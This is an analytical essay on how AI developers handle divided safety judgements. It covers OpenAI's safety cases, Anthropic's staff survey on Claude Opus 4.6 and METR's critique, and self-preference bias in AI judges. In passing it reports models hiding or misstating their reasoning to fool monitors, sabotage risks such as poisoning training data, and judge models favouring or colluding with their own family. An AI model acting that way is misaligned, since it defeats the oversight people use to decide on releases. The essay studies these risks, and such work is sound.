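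OpenAI had written in September that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. In April 2025 the testers needed a good enough reason to stop the GPT-4o update. With a safety case, the people who want to proceed have to show that the risk is acceptable, and they haven't done so if half the reviewers remain unconvinced. The default then favours caution, as it does when a Speaker refuses to create a majority.

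This only works if the reviewers are free to remain unconvinced. OpenAI's staff write the documentation and other people at OpenAI judge it. In September, the company was still working on a framework to formalize these practices. Safety cases are also still only a goal, so a reviewer could accept a weaker argument because nobody can yet produce a better one.

OpenAI has made at least one requirement firmer since the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. For Astra, it introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation before wider internal use, according to its statement on AI policy, which mentions no condition about autonomy. The new requirement is close to what critics thought the old framework required, although an evaluation is not a set of safeguards.

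Any OpenAI employee can propose that the company publish an incident in which its safeguards failed, and the Safety Advisory Group decides if people disagree, 日本時事新聞 reports. The group's members lead the company that the incident would embarrass, and the rule doesn't specify which way they should break the tie. A convention like the Speaker's could require publication whenever opinion is divided, unless the details would help an attacker.

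### Staff who doubt that the strongest models are safe to release

Disagreement inside the leading companies had become much broader by late 2026. On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by the news site Axios, that many employees no longer believed the two companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. Mills drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, who said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

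Some employees thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Some feared that executives would put profit before safety, and employees at more than one company felt that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. The spokesperson also cited a recent delay in training a model, which gave Anthropic more time to work on security.

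The report is good evidence that some employees have serious doubts, but poor evidence of how many do. Mills's sources are anonymous, "many employees" could mean a small or large share of the staff, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a journalist. But employees who own shares in their company could lose money if it held back its best models, so they are somewhat more believable when they argue for holding back.

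Testers' doubts may also matter more as tests become less reliable. Researchers told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. The GPT-4o update did well in a user trial partly because its training had rewarded the kind of approval the trial measured. More worryingly, a model that can mislead its monitors could do well on safety tests through deception, and the unease of people who work with it every day might again be the first sign of a problem.

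In their responses, neither company specified how many objections would stop a release. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, even a unanimous Safety Advisory Group can only make a recommendation. If Anthropic is right that an unreleased model can still be dangerous, a rule against releasing a model when reviewers are divided would not be enough. The companies would also need to decide in advance whether a split should stop their staff from using the model or stop its training.

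## Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6

OpenAI did not say how many testers had doubts about its GPT-4o update, but Anthropic published a count of its staff's answers when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It had asked 16 technical staff whether the model could soon replace a junior colleague, and five said it probably could or already did. After contacting those five again, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed this.

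### A threshold that tests could no longer rule out

Anthropic wanted to know whether Opus 4.6 had reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, which a model crosses when it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. Even a junior researcher has to keep a project going for weeks and cope with vague instructions, so skill at short tasks isn't enough. Anthropic treats the threshold as a warning sign because models that can do AI research might speed up progress so much that the company's methods for assessing and reducing risk stop working.

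When a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic must protect it against theft to the security standard in AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards Opus 4.6 already had. Anthropic must also write an "affirmative case", an argument that identifies the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and explains how the company has made them acceptable.

For earlier models, Anthropic had relied on automated research tasks to judge whether a model could replace a researcher. Failing the tasks was enough to rule this out, but passing them did not prove it, because the model might still lack other necessary skills.

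Opus 4.6 passed most of the tests. One task is to speed up a piece of low-level code, and Anthropic estimates that a person would need about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. Opus 4.6 made it 190 times faster with Anthropic's usual scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work) and 427 times faster with an experimental one. It scored 0.61 on a broader set of research tasks, where only a score below 0.6 would have ruled out its having reached the threshold. It failed a few tasks, including the harder part of writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language. But Anthropic concluded that most of the tests no longer provided useful evidence, and based its decision mainly on the staff survey.

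### Who made the decision

A new team called Takeoff Intel wrote a report evaluating the model's research ability, and a second internal team, Alignment Stress Testing, criticised it. The report and the criticism went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of applying Anthropic's safety policy, and to the chief executive. Those two made the final decision that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold.

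Anthropic also consulted outside experts about the final results, but everyone who wrote the report, criticised it or decided on it worked for the company. The second team's job is to find fault, which gives this process an advantage over a single manager's judgement. But the team could not block the decision, and Anthropic does not explain in its system card what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree.

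### The sixteen answers

Anthropic's earlier surveys focused on the heaviest users of its models. This time it deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles. Heavy users may have jobs that are unusually easy to automate, so their answers can exaggerate what a model could do across the company, but people who seldom use a model know less about it. Anthropic acknowledged both problems and wanted to survey a wider range of staff in future.

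The main question was whether three months of improvements to its scaffold and tools could make Opus 4.6 a "drop-in replacement" for a researcher in the respondent's field at L4, Anthropic's entry-level grade. Eleven respondents thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already replace such a researcher.

In their other answers, respondents estimated that the model raised their productivity by between 30 and 700 per cent, with a median of 100 per cent. Some had seen it finish a junior researcher's week of work in less than a day with some help. But respondents also found that it lacked taste, struggled to change its plans in response to new information and lost track of context in large codebases. Nobody thought it was a bigger improvement on its predecessor than that model had been on the one before.

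### Why Anthropic contacted five people

Several of the five who answered "likely" or "already" had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with the view that the model could replace a researcher. Some doubted that it could handle a week-long task even with human help, and some said it barely made them more productive. Anthropic therefore contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

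This is a sensible reason to ask again, because people do misread survey questions, and a company that knows of a mistake should try to correct it. But Anthropic contacted all five people, though only "several" of them had given surprising answers. It does not report contacting any of the other eleven, whose answers could also have been inconsistent. One person told Anthropic that the model had raised their productivity by 700 per cent, or eightfold. If that person also thought the model unlikely to replace a junior researcher, it would have been worth asking them about those answers too.

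Anthropic has a partial answer to this. If people tended to imagine too easy a threshold, correcting them could only change a yes to a no, because anyone who expected the model to fail an easier test would also expect it to fail a harder one. The eleven who said no needed checking only if some of them had imagined too hard a threshold, such as replacing an experienced researcher. Anthropic could have found that out by asking them.

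### What one-sided follow-up does to a count

Suppose one in five respondents would change their answer after a conversation, whatever that answer was. If Anthropic contacts all 16, on average one of the five worried respondents is reassured and 2.2 of the other eleven become worried, so the number of worried staff rises from 5 to 6.2. If Anthropic contacts only the five worried respondents, the number falls to 4.

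Nobody in this example lies or feels pressured, and every change of mind may be an improvement. The two counts differ only because the company chose whom to ask.

The size of the error depends only on the eleven people left out. Let *a* be the share of the five who would change their answer and *b* the share of the eleven who would. Contacting everyone gives a count of 5(1 − *a*) + 11*b*, while contacting only the five gives 5(1 − *a*), so the error is 11*b*.

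Anthropic reported that all five had changed their answers, so *a* was 1 and its count was 0. If it had contacted everyone, the count would have been 11*b*, which is 0 if none of the other eleven would have changed their answers and 2.2 if one in five would have. The reported figure is therefore correct only if all eleven were sure of their answers and had understood the question.

The example also suggests that the five were not just wavering. If each had a one-in-five chance of changing their answer, the chance that all five would change is 1 in 3,125. Either they had misunderstood the question, as Anthropic believes, or something about the conversations changed their minds.

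Senators also change their votes under persuasion, but both parties can lobby them, and the roll call records each final vote. In its survey, Anthropic followed up only with employees who gave worrying answers. It could have avoided this by contacting everyone or by deciding beforehand which contradictions would prompt a follow-up. It could also have used a follow-up interviewer who did not know how each person had answered the main question.

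### A survey without a pass mark

Anthropic had not decided in advance how many worried answers would count against ruling out the threshold. The survey was meant to inform the Responsible Scaling Officer, who could weigh it however they chose. Anthropic did write that a model at the threshold should get "many affirmative responses" from staff in most or all parts of the company.

By that description, five out of 16 might not have been enough. Each person judged only their own field, so a few positive answers could mean that a few kinds of research were easy to automate. Anthropic could have published the original answers and still argued that the model fell short. That would have been more persuasive than a count of zero that depended on private conversations.

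In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a two-part blog review of the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz asked how many positive answers would have forced Anthropic to act, and whether it was more than one. The number matters because it determines whether the follow-up could change the result. Suppose the threshold in the example above had been five worried respondents. The original answers would meet it, as would the 6.2 from contacting everyone, but the 4 from contacting only the worried group would not, so whoever decided whom to contact would also decide the finding.

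A company can still move a pass mark after setting it, as Anthropic did with a test of biological risk. Experts use the model to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, and graders count the critical failures in their plans. Anthropic originally regarded an average below 4.5 failures out of 18 as an important sign of danger. After further analysis and expert advice, it lowered the figure to 1.8, so a model now has to be more helpful before it raises concern. The change did not affect the finding on Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6 failures. Readers can check this because Anthropic published both pass marks, but they can't check the survey in a similar way.

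### METR's review of the survey

Anthropic used the survey again in a risk report later that month, stating that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 "meets the threshold as defined". It did not repeat the figures of 11, 3 and 2, but referred readers to the part of the system card that contains them.

METR then reviewed this part of the risk report. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations, and could have vetoed publication of the review. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticizes the questions more than the follow-up.

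METR's most important objection was to the answer options. The most reassuring one was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1 per cent had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 45 per cent. If all 16 respondents had thought there was a 40 per cent chance, the survey would still have produced a count of zero. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1 per cent, or letting people give any percentage.

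Mowshowitz had made a similar point in February, arguing that the company should treat the model as having crossed the threshold even if the chance was only 10 per cent, because ruling that out requires more than thinking it unlikely. His figure is debatable, but a survey that can't distinguish a 1 per cent chance from a 45 per cent chance isn't enough by itself to rule out that the model crossed the threshold.

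METR also thought the wording might encourage reassuring answers. The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, the next safety level, and its first sentence described staff's answers as a main input on ruling that level "out or in". The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months, so an employee who did expect to see them had to contradict the form. METR rated this a minor issue.

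METR gave the same rating to the selective follow-up. Employees may feel more pressure to sound reassuring in a conversation than on a form, but METR saw nothing in the summaries to suggest that Anthropic had pressed them hard. Mowshowitz was more suspicious and wondered whether staff had been reminded how important it was not to answer yes. METR's view deserves more weight because it had better evidence. Even so, a company's summary of a conversation is unlikely to show whether an employee felt pressure.

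One of the five did not directly answer the question after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the answer as a no. In effect, Anthropic broke a very small tie by choosing the reading that suited it. METR considered this inaccurate and proposed saying that fifteen participants put the chance below 50 per cent and one did not directly answer. METR (2026) treated the miscount as a significant issue in its original review, but removed the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the risk report.

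The small sample was another weakness. If 17 per cent of the technical staff would have said yes, a random sample of 16 would still include nobody who said yes about one time in twenty. Anthropic's sample was not random, so the real uncertainty is larger. Some respondents had been using earlier versions of the model. METR's own experiments on AI and programmers' productivity led it to doubt that people judge such things accurately in surveys.

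Finally, METR questioned whether the survey covered the right danger. Models might do all the experiments and engineering while people only chose the research direction. Research would not be fully automated, but progress could still become dangerously fast.

METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the fact that, after months of public use, no one had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 had largely automated a risky field of science. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed. The officer and the chief executive decided in February, before those months of use. They seem to have reached the right answer, but the survey was a weak basis for it, and the same method could give a wrong answer about a stronger model.

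### A precaution that did not depend on the survey

Anthropic had anticipated some of this trouble. When it released the previous model, Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later, more capable frontier model. Each report would meet the standard of the affirmative case that AI R&D-4 requires. The company said it did not want its compliance to depend on "difficult and subjective assessments" of what a model could do.

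Much like the Speaker's convention, this promise fixed what would happen in a doubtful case before anyone knew the details. Anthropic's system card describes Opus 4.6 as in a "gray zone" where a clean rule-out was difficult. A manager with full discretion could have used the count of zero to skip the extra work, but the promise required the company to write the report whatever the 16 employees said.

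Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* examines eight ways the model could cause serious harm by its own actions, such as hiding weaknesses in code or poisoning the training data of later models. It concludes that the overall risk is "very low but not negligible". METR (2026) also reviewed this report and agreed with the conclusion, although it found several supporting claims weak. As with the survey, METR was more confident because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

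The sabotage report and the security that Opus 4.6 already had met both obligations that come with crossing the threshold. Anthropic was therefore doing roughly what it would have done if it had decided that the model had crossed the threshold, so the disputed survey made less practical difference than readers might expect from the argument about it.

Peter Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought Anthropic should have done much more. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he called the reliance on a survey "crazy" and said the company's original commitments would probably have required a temporary halt to development. The rules in force in February required security and a written argument, not a halt. His objection is therefore stronger as a criticism of how the rules had changed than as a claim that Anthropic broke them.

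The precaution also had limits. Anthropic published the sabotage report on 10 February, a few days after the model's release, which was too late for outsiders to use it to argue against the release. The report itself would not have stopped a dangerous model from doing anything. If its argument had been poor, Anthropic's own people would again have decided whether to accept it.

Anthropic had two other options. It could have recorded that it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, and treated the threshold as crossed. It had done something similar with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, applying ASL-3 safeguards against biological and chemical weapons when it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them. In February 2026 this would have required little extra work, because the company was already meeting the obligations. Readers would also have learned that the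 evidence was unclear, instead of seeing a unanimous survey.

The other option was to postpone the release. A few weeks would have been enough to question the other eleven employees and test the model on longer projects. As with the GPT-4o update, customers already had a working model. But Anthropic would have lost revenue, and later experience suggests that the delay would not have prevented any harm of this kind. Mowshowitz criticized the process but thought Anthropic was right to release the model with its existing safeguards. Treating the threshold as crossed was the better option, since it would have dealt with the uncertainty with almost no downside.

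### What Anthropic changed for later models

Anthropic's next major assessment, of Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, used a different threshold. Under version 3.1 of the company's policy, a model met the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it could dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. The first condition is much harder to meet than replacing one junior researcher. The second covers the danger METR thought the survey had missed, which was that progress could accelerate before machines do everything.

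In February, Anthropic described the margin between Opus 4.6 and the threshold as unclear. Mythos Preview was a stronger model, yet Anthropic wrote that it did not seem close to being able to substitute for the company's researchers, "especially relatively senior ones". Much of this apparent distance came from moving the threshold, and Anthropic admitted that it had become moderately less confident that the danger had not yet arrived.

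Anthropic surveyed its staff again, with 18 participants. One thought that the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, and four thought there was a 50 per cent chance of having one after three months of work on the scaffold. If these were five different people, they made up 28 per cent of the sample, close to the 31 per cent who had first given worrying answers about Opus 4.6.

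Anthropic did not contact any of the 18 respondents and published their answers unchanged, which is a clear improvement on the earlier survey. METR had sent Anthropic a draft list of objections to that survey on 25 March, though Anthropic does not connect the change to the objections. Anthropic also said it suspected the numbers would go down after a "clarifying dialogue", as they had the last time. That earlier drop followed conversations with only the worried respondents, so it does not show what talking to all 18 would have done.

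Anthropic considered the new results consistent with the model not being a drop-in replacement. Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the company should have asked whether the results ruled out the model being one, and he thought they did not. An ambiguous survey can be consistent with either conclusion, so the result depends on which question the company asks, much as the effect of a tied vote in a parliament depends on how the motion is worded.

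The survey mattered less this time because the finding rested mainly on what Anthropic describes as a qualitative judgement by the Responsible Scaling Officer, based on conversations with employees and observation of their work. Anthropic concedes that the basis for such a judgement is hard to show to others. In February the officer had at least received a form with 16 answers that METR could later examine. This time the same employee both gathered and weighed the most important evidence.

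To make up for this, Anthropic published examples of the model's mistakes. In one, Mythos Preview was trying to speed up some code and ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code in the hope of a lucky measurement. In another, it wrote a technical tutorial in which the user kept finding errors, even after asking it twice to check its facts. The examples show what the officer meant by a shortcoming, but not how often such mistakes happen, and Anthropic chose which ones to publish.

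Anthropic made similar findings about later models. It judged Claude Opus 5 comparable in AI research to Claude Mythos 5, the strongest model of June 2026, and again concluded that it was "not close to substituting" for its researchers. Anthropic then revised its policy further. The changes listed in its August risk report include another updated threshold for automated AI research and new rules on governance and review. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested an outside review of the August report, and thinks it should request one next time.

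In the same risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after recent cybersecurity incidents, as described in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic says it kept the higher estimate when it released Mythos 5.1 in September. Staff who judge their employer's models can evidently still reach a conclusion the company would rather avoid, at least after incidents that are already public.

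Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which was released in November, includes METR's own opinion on automated research. METR (2026) was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. It also considered the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR relied partly on a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher at Anthropic, so some of its evidence still came from the company's staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, was not reassured by Anthropic's treatment of the subject and accused the company of gaslighting its readers. METR has since published a separate assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, using much more internal information.

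## AI models that judge their own developer's models

Anthropic could ask 16 employees for their opinion of Claude Opus 4.6, but its safety tests of the model produced thousands of transcripts, too many for a small team to read closely. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded Opus 4.6's behaviour in an automated audit. The audit's value therefore depends on whether Claude can fairly judge a closely related model.

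### How a model acts as a judge

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) compares three common methods for using a model as a judge. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. In direct assessment, it reads one answer and gives it a score. In rubric-based evaluation, it receives a list of criteria, such as "no commas", and decides whether the answer meets each one.

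A developer can also use several judges. If two disagree, a third can break the tie, which in effect gives it a casting vote. Taking the majority of three judges has the same result, because the third vote matters only when the first two differ. Unless the developer adds a rule for breaking ties, the third judge's vote is discretionary, so any bias in that judge directly affects the outcome.

### Separating self-preference from quality

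Interest in this bias grew after Arjun Panickssery and colleagues reported in a 2024 paper that models better at recognising their own summaries also tended to favour them more. But a model that writes better answers than its rival should prefer its own. Self-preference is therefore only the amount by which a judge rates its own output above what human ratings or a checkable answer would support.

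Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, express this as a formula. Let δ be the quality of the judge's own answer minus the quality of the other answer, and let *b* be the judge's bias towards its own. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability. An unbiased judge picks the first answer with probability σ(δ), and the biased judge picks it with probability σ(δ + *b*). The self-preference score is the average, over all questions, of

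σ(δ + *b*) − σ(δ).

Nobody can observe δ directly, so Chen and colleagues used the combined verdict of three other models as the unbiased, or "gold", judgement. In one comparison, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers 52.3 per cent of the time, while Meta's Llama-3.1-70B preferred Qwen's answers 50 per cent of the time and the gold judges preferred them 54.5 per cent of the time. Measured against the gold judgement, Qwen if anything underrated its own answers, although a comparison with Llama alone would suggest self-preference.

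The gold judges are fallible too. They agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 sampled questions. Each comparison also used only 500 questions, so chance could produce a gap of two points.

### Why close comparisons suffer most

Suppose a judge has a small bias of *b* = 0.2. The table shows how often it would pick its own answer.

| Quality of its own answer | δ | Without bias | With bias |
|---|---|---|---|
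| Much better | 3 | 95.3% | 96.1% |
| Slightly worse | −0.1 | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| Much worse | −3 | 4.7% | 5.7% |

The bias changes the result by a percentage point or less in the clear cases, but it adds five points in the close case, enough to make the worse answer win more often than not. The effect is larger in the close case because σ is steepest where the answers are equally good. At that point, a small bias *b* adds about *b*/4 to the probability.

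The effect is stronger if the judge always picks whichever answer it scores higher. Its bias then reverses the verdict only when its own answer is worse by less than 0.2, but it picks its own answer every time the two are equal. A developer could check such a judge on clear cases, find no errors, and then use it to break ties, which it would always break in favor of its own answer.

The ICLR blog post *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* describes an experiment with two closely matched models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each answered 10,000 instructions, and the experimenters trained a new model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then each compared the two new models on 805 new questions. GPT-4o narrowly preferred the model trained on its own answers, by 407 to 396, while Claude preferred the one trained on its answers, by 489 to 314. The ranking therefore depended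 on the judge, but without human ratings the experiment can't show whether both judges were biased or only one.

### How large the bias is

Pombal and colleagues tested 12 judges on computer code, where running a program shows whether it works. They used 5,685 tests from 177 programming problems and counted how often a judge passed code that had failed a test. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to make this mistake with its own code as with code from unrelated models, even though it was the most accurate judge overall, with 97 per cent of its verdicts correct.

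One innocent explanation is that GPT-5 writes good code and its rare mistakes are hard to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared only programs of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio fell but stayed between about 7 and 15 in each of the three groups with data on its own code. Several other judges showed no clear favouritism on code.

The same researchers also used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by people. GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of five models did, after an adjustment for its general strictness. Meta's Llama models did not favour themselves. A difference of four points could change the order of leading models, although the panel's scores are only an estimate of what the answers deserved.

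Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that much of the reported bias of models toward their own answers comes from confusion. A model that gets a question wrong may also fail to recognise the right answer, so it may vote for its own wrong answer more or less at random. To test this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge votes for the replacement just as often, its preference doesn't depend on who wrote the answer.

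They repeated four earlier studies with this control, using 37,448 comparisons. On average, the control accounted for 89.6 per cent of the measured self-preference. In the summarisation experiments from 2024, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted less often for their own inferior summaries than for those of other models. But some large models kept a substantial bias. On a test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B voted for its own wrong answers 65 per cent of the time, and an excess of 23 percentage points remained after the control, though this result is based on only 58 questions.

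This control may also explain why two studies disagree about how self-preference varies with model size. Chen and colleagues found far more of it in small models, with an excess of 41.7 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 2.1 points for a much larger one. On the same set of questions, Roytburg and colleagues found almost none in the smallest Qwen2.5 model and more in larger models from the same family. The smallest model voted for its own inferior answers about half the time, as it would if it voted at random. Random voting would look like a large self-preference against a much better opponent, because it would give the weaker side half the wins.

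*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) likewise found no significant self-preference among ten judges after accounting for the quality of the work and for differences between judges. Kimi K2.6 had seemed the most biased, but nearly every other judge also rated its work highly. Labels did cause bias in both directions when they named the judge or another model as the author.

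The best evidence that some bias remains comes from Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*. They collected 9,312 judgements from four families of models and compared how judges from different families rated the same answers. Answers received more support from a judge in the same family as the model that wrote them, by an average of 6.7 percentage points, ranging from 3.4 for Llama to 8.4 for Google's Gemma. Differences in the quality of the answers can't explain this gap, because every judge saw the same ones. Adding human verdicts to the analysis barely changed the result.

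The judges in that experiment were all older models with openly available weights, and they assessed answers from related models, not their own. The result therefore can't be applied directly to Claude or GPT models in late 2026. Estimates of the effect range from zero to large depending on the model and task, so a developer needs to test its chosen judge on the kind of work that judge will assess.

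### Anthropic's test of Claude

Anthropic ran such a test for the Opus 4.6 system card because it worried that Claude might "intentionally or accidentally, collude" with a model it recognised as Claude. It asked several Claude models to judge transcripts of an AI agent at work, some of which showed the agent doing something unacceptable, such as giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user. Anthropic told each judge that the agent was either Claude or another company's leading model, and the judge scored the agent's safety from 0 to 10. The agent was actually a different model from any of the judges.

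Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave measurably more lenient scores when they believed they were judging Claude, especially if the instructions reminded them that they were Claude. For Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points. The Opus 4.5 result is reassuring about the audit of Opus 4.6, which Opus 4.5 graded. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the difference for that model was also below 0.2 points in the same test, and the difference for Sonnet 4.6 was between those for Mythos Preview and Haiku 4.5.

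Changing only the label isolates the label's effect. But as Anthropic acknowledges, the test does not show whether Claude can recognise its own work without being told, or whether it is more lenient when it does. A judge might ignore the name "Claude" and still overlook a mistake because it would have made the same one.

The label's effect could also be larger than the average in borderline cases. If the label made no difference to nine out of ten transcripts and added two points to the tenth, the average difference would be 0.2. Two points could easily turn a worrying score into an acceptable one. Anthropic could check for this by publishing separate results for clear and ambiguous transcripts.

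Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 lists an evaluation of "self-recognition bias". Claude also reviews the company's alignment assessments, and as it does more of this work, a small bias could affect more of the evidence people use to decide whether to release a model.

### Hiding names and swapping answers

The easiest remedy is to hide which model wrote which answer. This prevents the kind of favouritism that Anthropic found in Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but a judge can still favour text that resembles its own. Awuni and colleagues found that each token, or piece of a word, was on average about twice as probable to a judge from the same family as the model that wrote it. Accounting for this reduced the estimated bias towards the judge's own family by 61 per cent, although they caution that the result doesn't prove familiarity causes the bias.

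Chen and colleagues also tried to remove the resemblance by having another model rewrite both answers in the same style. The excess for one small Llama model fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Rewriting is riskier with safety evidence, because the rewriter could drop or soften the sentence that shows what a model did wrong.

Judges also tend to favour the answer they read first. Awuni and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, and the judges changed their choice in 55.4 per cent of pairs. Random mistakes alone are unlikely to explain so many reversals. If a judge picks one of the answers with probability *p* in either order, its two verdicts differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most a half. Gemma changed its choice in 78.8 per cent of pairs, so the order must have determined many of its choices.

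Averaging the two verdicts cancels out this effect of order but does not remove self-preference. Awuni and colleagues found the 6.7-point gap after averaging. Averaging also turns every pair whose verdict reverses with the order into a tie, even if one answer was better, so a judge that is very sensitive to order provides little useful information.

### Panels and third judges

Using another developer's model as the judge prevents a model from grading itself. A panel combines judges from several developers. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of judges from five model families was generally less biased than its individual members and at least as accurate, but some self-preference remained.

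The larger problem is that models from different companies make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. Kohli compared their answers on 1,000 items with the majority view of 100 people. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation of *r*, the panel is worth about

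*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. The correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2. The panel was right 72 per cent of the time, almost the same as its best member alone.

The formula also suggests that a third judge adds only about a quarter of an independent vote, since with the same correlation two judges are worth 1.44 votes and three are worth 1.68. Choosing the third judge from a different company would not help much, because each of the three pairs with the most similar errors were judges from two different companies. Claude and Google's Gemini had the most similar errors.

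Panels can't correct a bias that all their members share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that models' ratings of how wordy an answer was had a correlation of 0.87 with its raw length, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. Adding more models or swapping the order of answers would not reveal this bias, and strong agreement between the models might even make the ratings look more reliable.

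A developer also shouldn't choose the third judge after seeing the first two disagree. If it knows how the available models usually vote, it can pick one that is likely to give the result it wants. Naming the third judge in advance would prevent this, but that judge could still be biased.

Kohli used a stricter method for the few ties left after all nine models had voted. A fixed calculation, based on the item's number and the votes, picked the answer. This constrained tie-break leaves no role for any judge's preferences, and it works well in an experiment, where the aim is to avoid favouring any answer. In a safety evaluation it would be as likely to choose the dangerous option as the safe one, whereas the Speaker's convention is meant to keep things as they are.

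### Letting the judge declare a tie

If a judge must always pick a winner, even a trivial difference between two answers will decide the result. Pombal and colleagues allow ties in pairwise comparisons. They show the judge each pair in both orders and record a tie if it picks a different winner each time or declares a tie both times. If it picks a winner once and declares a tie once, they record a win for the one it picked.

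In the earlier example, the judge overrated its own answer by 0.2. Suppose it now declares a tie whenever the two scores are within 0.2 of each other. Its own answer can no longer beat a better one, because the bias is no larger than the margin. But the ties still favor the judge's answer. With 0.2 added to its score, that answer ties when it is really between 0 and 0.4 worse, and wins when it is even slightly better.

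Letting an AI judge declare ties prevents its worst mistakes but doesn't make it neutral. If a developer treats a tie between its new model and the old one as proof that the new one is no less safe, a biased judge can help the new model without ever declaring it the winner. The developer could instead require the new model to win clearly, or decide beforehand that people will examine every tie.

A judge may also declare too many ties. Awuni and colleagues excluded a fifth model, Falcon 40B, from their main results partly because it rated 88.5 per cent of comparisons as ties. If people had to decide every tie, such a judge would save them very little work.

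### Sending close cases to people

When models disagree about a case, it is reasonable to have a person review it. In Kohli's experiment, the panel was right 90.9 per cent of the time when all nine models agreed and 63.1 per cent of the time when they did not. They disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 items. People who reviewed all 681 would see about 251 of the panel's 280 mistakes, but they would have to judge about two-thirds of the items themselves. They would miss the other 29 mistakes, where all the models agreed on the wrong answer. Checking a random sample of unanimous verdicts would at least show how common such mistakes are.

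The sentence task was deliberately full of items people disagree on, so the workload might be smaller on other tasks. Pombal and colleagues found that dropping criteria that judges disagreed on reduced self-preference, which also suggests that disagreement is a useful warning. But dropping such criteria from a safety test could remove the hardest questions, so it would be better to have people judge them.

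If a program can check the answer, the developer should run the program rather than ask a model to guess the result. People are most useful for questions that no program can settle, but they don't always agree. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, two trained annotators gave the same verdict on only 266 of 400 comparisons, even though neither knew which model had written which answer. A developer that relies on human review therefore still needs a rule for split verdicts, and if the reviewers are its own employees, they also have a stake in the result.

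## Outside evaluators who depend on the developer

Developers can ask outsiders to evaluate their models. An outside evaluator draws no salary from the developer but can still have a stake in pleasing it. The developer decides what the evaluator may see, and it may also pay for the work, remove passages from the report, and choose whether to invite the evaluator back or offer them a job.

### What outsiders can check without permission

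Some checks need no cooperation from the developer. The research group Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with fixed answers, on eight models released between 2023 and 2025, each from a different developer. It compared its results with the published scores. Seven of those scores came from the developers, and the eighth, for a model from the French company Mistral, came from a third party whose figure Mistral had endorsed.

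Chance could explain every difference between the published scores and Epoch AI's. Meta had the largest apparent exaggeration, reporting 69.8 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick, compared with 67 per cent in Epoch AI's rerun. Epoch AI concludes that systematic over-estimation is rare.

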